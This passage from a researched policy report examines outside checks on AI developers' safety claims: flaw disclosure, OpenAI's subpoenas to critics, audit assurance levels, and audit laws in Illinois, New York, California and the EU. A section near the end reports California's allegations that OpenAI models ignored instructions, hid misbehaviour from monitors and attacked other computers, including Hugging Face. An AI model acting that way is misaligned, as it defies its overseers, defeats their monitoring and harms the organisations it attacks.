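Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that people who test ordinary software follow established rules about whom to tell about a weakness and when, but that he had no such rules for AI. A flaw in a model may also affect every business that has built a product on it, so telling only the developer may leave many others exposed. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure, with a process for settling disputes about whether something counts as a flaw.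 That process matters because a biased or dangerous answer is often harder to define than a software bug. Longpre and co-authors proposed another flaw-reporting scheme in 2025.

These protections would help most with models that the public can already use. They would not let researchers test models that a company uses only internally, or protect critics who write about the company without testing its models.

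### OpenAI's subpoenas

On 19 August 2025 a man came to Johnston's home with legal documents from OpenAI. Johnston was then the Midas Project's only employee, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. He had published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's transformation from a nonprofit, and organised an open letter about its restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. OpenAI wanted to know which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors he had spoken to, and what he had told them.

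At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas that year. One was Encode, a three-person group that had helped draft SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, says in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* that a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI demanded, among other things, all of Encode's documents and messages about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI".

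OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors had funded or coordinated with its critics. According to The Decoder, Kwon pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and said that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard practice.

Part of this explanation is reasonable. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments (Fortune, 2025), and a company may want to know whether a rival is paying the people who oppose it in court. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to the group (quoted in The Decoder). Johnston also denied that his organisation had ever taken money from Musk.

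The request about SB 53 is harder to explain, because the bill was not the subject of Musk's lawsuit and a question about Musk's money would not have required all of Encode's messages about it. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company had lobbied against it. Calvin saw the subpoena as an attempt to intimidate critics, though the public evidence cannot establish OpenAI's motive.

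A subpoena can be costly even if the recipient has nothing to hide. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover his nonprofit after news reports about the case, according to Futurism. The request for the names of former employees could do more lasting harm. Critics without access depend on former employees, and one who is still bound by a confidentiality agreement might stop talking to a group that could have to hand over its records.

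Both groups kept criticising OpenAI. In February 2026, Calvin publicly supported the Midas Project's reading of the company's framework. However, we cannot observe the people who decided to say nothing.

### What critics stand to gain

Johnston's and Calvin's denials rule out one funder but do not identify who pays for their work. Critics should disclose their funders for the same reason that METR should disclose its donors' interests. Donors to a campaign for stricter laws probably hope to read that companies are unsafe, and a nonprofit that depends on them may find it awkward to report that a company has behaved well.

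Critics can have conflicts of interest without taking money from anyone with a stake in the result. Encode helped write SB 53, so it has an interest in showing that the law matters. Its founder and president, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven experts behind the AI Safety Index, so she may have helped grade OpenAI after it had subpoenaed Encode. The institute said it had chosen experts without conflicts of interest. Revanur may well have graded fairly, but readers cannot check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

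The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning organisation. It describes its mission on its website as "Fighting for a human future" and invites visitors to take action. One indicator in its Index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully. Readers who disagree with the institute's politics can discount this indicator, because the institute publishes its evidence for each indicator.

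Small groups also need publicity to attract donors and make companies respond. An accusation that OpenAI has broken the law makes a better headline than a finding that its framework is badly worded. News organisations face the same pressure, and some have their own disputes with AI companies, such as the copyright lawsuit by Mother Jones' parent organisation.

A critic who objects too readily is still worth reading, because it is informative when they find nothing wrong. Suppose a reader is 70% confident in a safety claim, and a critic objects to 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones. An objection should lower the reader's confidence only to 61%, because the critic also objects to most true claims. If the critic finds nothing wrong with the claim, the reader's confidence should rise to 90%. These figures assume that the published evidence would reveal most false claims. If a company has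 withheld the evidence that matters, even a hostile critic may find nothing to object to.

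## Audit standards and audit laws

A law can require a company to let in an auditor, whereas critics cannot make it show them evidence it has withheld. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to pass such a law for large AI developers.

### What makes a review an audit

An auditor measures a company against a stated standard, specifies how much confidence readers can place in the conclusion, and has a duty to report that conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic had some of these features, since METR published its conclusions and explained what it could not verify. But no outside standard determined how much evidence Anthropic had to supply or what would count as a failure.

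Suppose a company's safety framework requires a hacking test before every release. A reviewer might comment that the test looks easy. An auditor would also check the release records to see whether staff ran the test each time, and report how many releases the check covered. The standard would determine whether the auditor could fail the company for using an easy test. If it required only that the company follow its own framework, an easy test would be acceptable.

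Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor left out and why. They think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows what an auditor must see at each level, beyond what the lower levels require. The costs are the researchers' own loose estimates.

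| Level | What the auditor must see | Length and cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with its reasoning text and with safety filters on and off; written statements from the company; key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
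| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety as staff write them | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
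| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing; the hardware itself; facilities at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In practice, the two lower levels differ most in how much auditors rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model under examination is the one customers use. An AAL-2 auditor of Anthropic's staff survey would have had good reason to ask for the 16 original answers, and could then have found the missing one without Anthropic pointing it out.

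An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. An auditor who tested Claude with its bioweapon filters on could have correctly reported that the filters worked, while contractors were using models with the filters off. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want a certificate to lapse when something important changes, because a company can alter a filter or give a model a new tool within days of the audit.

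In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Independence requirements also rise with the level. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. At lower levels, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often set the threshold for this at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were AI developers of equal size would need at least seven of them to stay under 15%, and there may not be enough leading developers for several auditors to do that. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take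 on other kinds of work.

### Who should set the standards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that writing audit standards for AI is not enough and can do harm. Several organisations may publish inconsistent standards that nobody follows, and AI changes quickly enough to make a fixed standard obsolete. The paper proposes a permanent board to develop and update audit methods, as comparable bodies do in accounting and aviation. It also calls for audits to cover the whole process of developing a model, not only the finished product.

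Brundage and colleagues favour a similar body with powers over the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their credentials. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as engineering colleges re-measured pollution in Gujarat. Many of the board's members would come from outside both AI development and auditing, to make it harder for the industry to capture the board.

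Governments could also do some of the auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines audit regimes in nine industries. It concludes that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals, because the information is sensitive, the possible harm is large, and a company's claims are expensive to verify. It recommends leaving audits of governance and security, and tests that only query a model, mainly to private auditors under public supervision. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to do the public share of the work.

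### What the rules require

The Illinois law, SB 315, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with its safety framework. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

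WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York's RAISE Act requires a single audit when a developer first grows large enough to qualify. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in New York or California law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compared the Illinois law with the amended RAISE Act and also treats the audit as specific to Illinois. The table follows the two law firms. Its California entries describe two bills as their sponsors proposed them in 2025.

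| Rule | Who must undergo an audit | Who selects and pays the auditor | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits begin in January 2028) | Large developers, every year | The developer hires the auditor | A redacted summary | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| New York RAISE Act (law; takes effect in January 2027) | Nobody | No auditor required | Developers' own safety frameworks and reports | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
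| California SB 813 (bill) | Developers that volunteer for certification | The developer, from private bodies the state approves | Certifying bodies report to the state every year | None for staying out |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | Nobody, but auditors must enrol with the state | No change | Information about enrolled auditors | None for developers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", with some exceptions | The developer | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
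| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that agreed to it | The companies | No binding duty | None |

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. A developer in Illinois could therefore look for a lenient auditor, although the attorney general will receive the full report.

The Illinois fines are also small. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, so the fine for a first violation could be no more than a developer saved by skipping the audit. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at $600 million for a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and the EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself. The code lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer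 searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

The original version of SB 813 offered developers a reward instead of a fine, by letting a certified developer use its certificate as a defence if someone sued over harm its model had caused. This could persuade companies to accept audits, but it could also protect a company that had passed a poor audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

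The White House accord, which Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed in September, has the least force. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

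### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would give auditors a harder task than Illinois does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require an independent organisation to decide whether a developer's precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer could fail that audit even if it had fully followed its own framework. The government would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach.

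The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). Trahan's office has said that the bill would replace the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These limits on the states would last three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Technology companies reply that they need one set of national rules.

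On 1 December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should help her, but she will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

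### Liability for false statements

A safety claim can be somewhat credible without an auditor if the company would be penalized for making it falsely. If the threat of a lawsuit stopped half of the companies with false claims from making them, and deterred no company with a true one, it would raise a claim's credibility as much as a review that catches half of all false claims. In either case, an outsider who was initially 70% confident that the claim was true should become 82% confident.

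California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from misrepresenting whether they follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois will have a similar ban from January 2027, a year before its audits begin.

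The size of the penalty limits how much these laws can deter misleading claims. If such a claim let a company release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $50 million, a $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. Public embarrassment might be a stronger deterrent. SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a prosecutor may have to show what the company knew. A vague claim that risk is "low" is harder to prove false than a claim that monitors ran on every test, which can be checked against the records.

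The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices, and in 2026 it was conducting an inquiry into leading AI developers. Such an inquiry can be useful because the commission can demand internal documents that uninvited critics could not obtain, but it is not a finding that any developer deceived anyone.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive, because it was developing models that ignored instructions, tried to hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attacked other organisations' computers. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data through Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face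 "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. In a statement to the Associated Press, he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

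Some of the evidence came from OpenAI. The company told the state about some 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, and Bonta also relies on OpenAI's published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Companies might respond to such lawsuits by disclosing less. Laws that require them to report incidents reduce that problem, because a company cannot legally protect itself by staying silent.

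The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial company would each owe $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer who received a misleading statement. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

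A trial could also test OpenAI's safety claims more thoroughly than an invited review could. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, as Musk's lawyers did with Zico Kolter. But a court usually hears a case long after the harm, and the sides may settle before much of the evidence becomes public.

### Whether audits would reward paperwork

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement in Illinois. Its representative argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. Companies might then collect documents that satisfy the auditor without making their models safer. Evidence from the chemical industry supports this worry, because researchers found no measurable effect on accidents after the industry's Responsible Care program required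 outside certification.

The objection applies less to the Illinois law than to the FRONTIER Act. Whether a company followed its written framework is often a factual question, although the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that a framework's wording can be unclear. But such a narrow audit is also less useful. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the law, pointed out that a developer could do everything in its framework "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He supported the law as a first step and wants later laws to have outsiders judge whether a model is ready for release.

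Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. For example, a standard might require auditors to establish whether a model can help with a cyberattack, without naming a test that developers could train their models to pass. This gives auditors more discretion, so it works only if someone checks their judgement. That is a reason to create an oversight board before the law requires auditors to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

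### Whether enough auditors exist

An auditor of advanced AI may need to understand model training, biology, computer security and corporate governance. Few people know even two of these fields well, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Demand for auditors could also grow quickly. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the Illinois law's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

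Brundage and colleagues agree that demanding more audits than competent people can do would encourage auditors to lower their standards. They suggest combining specialists from several organisations under one lead auditor and training academic researchers to help. Experts who own shares in a company could help audit it if they disclosed the shares, but could not lead the audit. The law might also need to protect honest auditors from lawsuits, since a small firm could otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

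Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and its law covers only a handful of companies for now. Requiring audits also gives people a reason to become auditors, which they may not do while each audit depends on a developer's invitation. The shortage of auditors is therefore a better reason to start with a few large developers than to wait until there are enough auditors.

### Why companies support these laws

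OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI backs the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill. A company may support a weak rule to avoid a stronger one, or a costly rule because smaller competitors would struggle to meet it. Under SB 315, a developer writes the framework that its auditor will use, so it can influence how hard the audit is to pass.

But companies can have better reasons for supporting a law. A careful developer gains if its less careful rivals must meet the same requirements, and all developers save money if the states agree on one set of rules. Company support does not prove that a rule is weak. The federal audit that OpenAI supports would be more demanding than the one in Illinois, because the auditor would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough.

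A rule that companies welcomed can also restrict them. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match the three states' laws. Within months, the Midas Project used the framework to accuse OpenAI of leaving required risk levels out of its system cards.

The people who propose audits have interests too. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits to be compulsory for all developers of advanced AI, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that could carry them out. Lawmakers can allow for these interests by checking what a proposal would let an auditor see, which auditors the company could hire, and whether the company could fail the audit.
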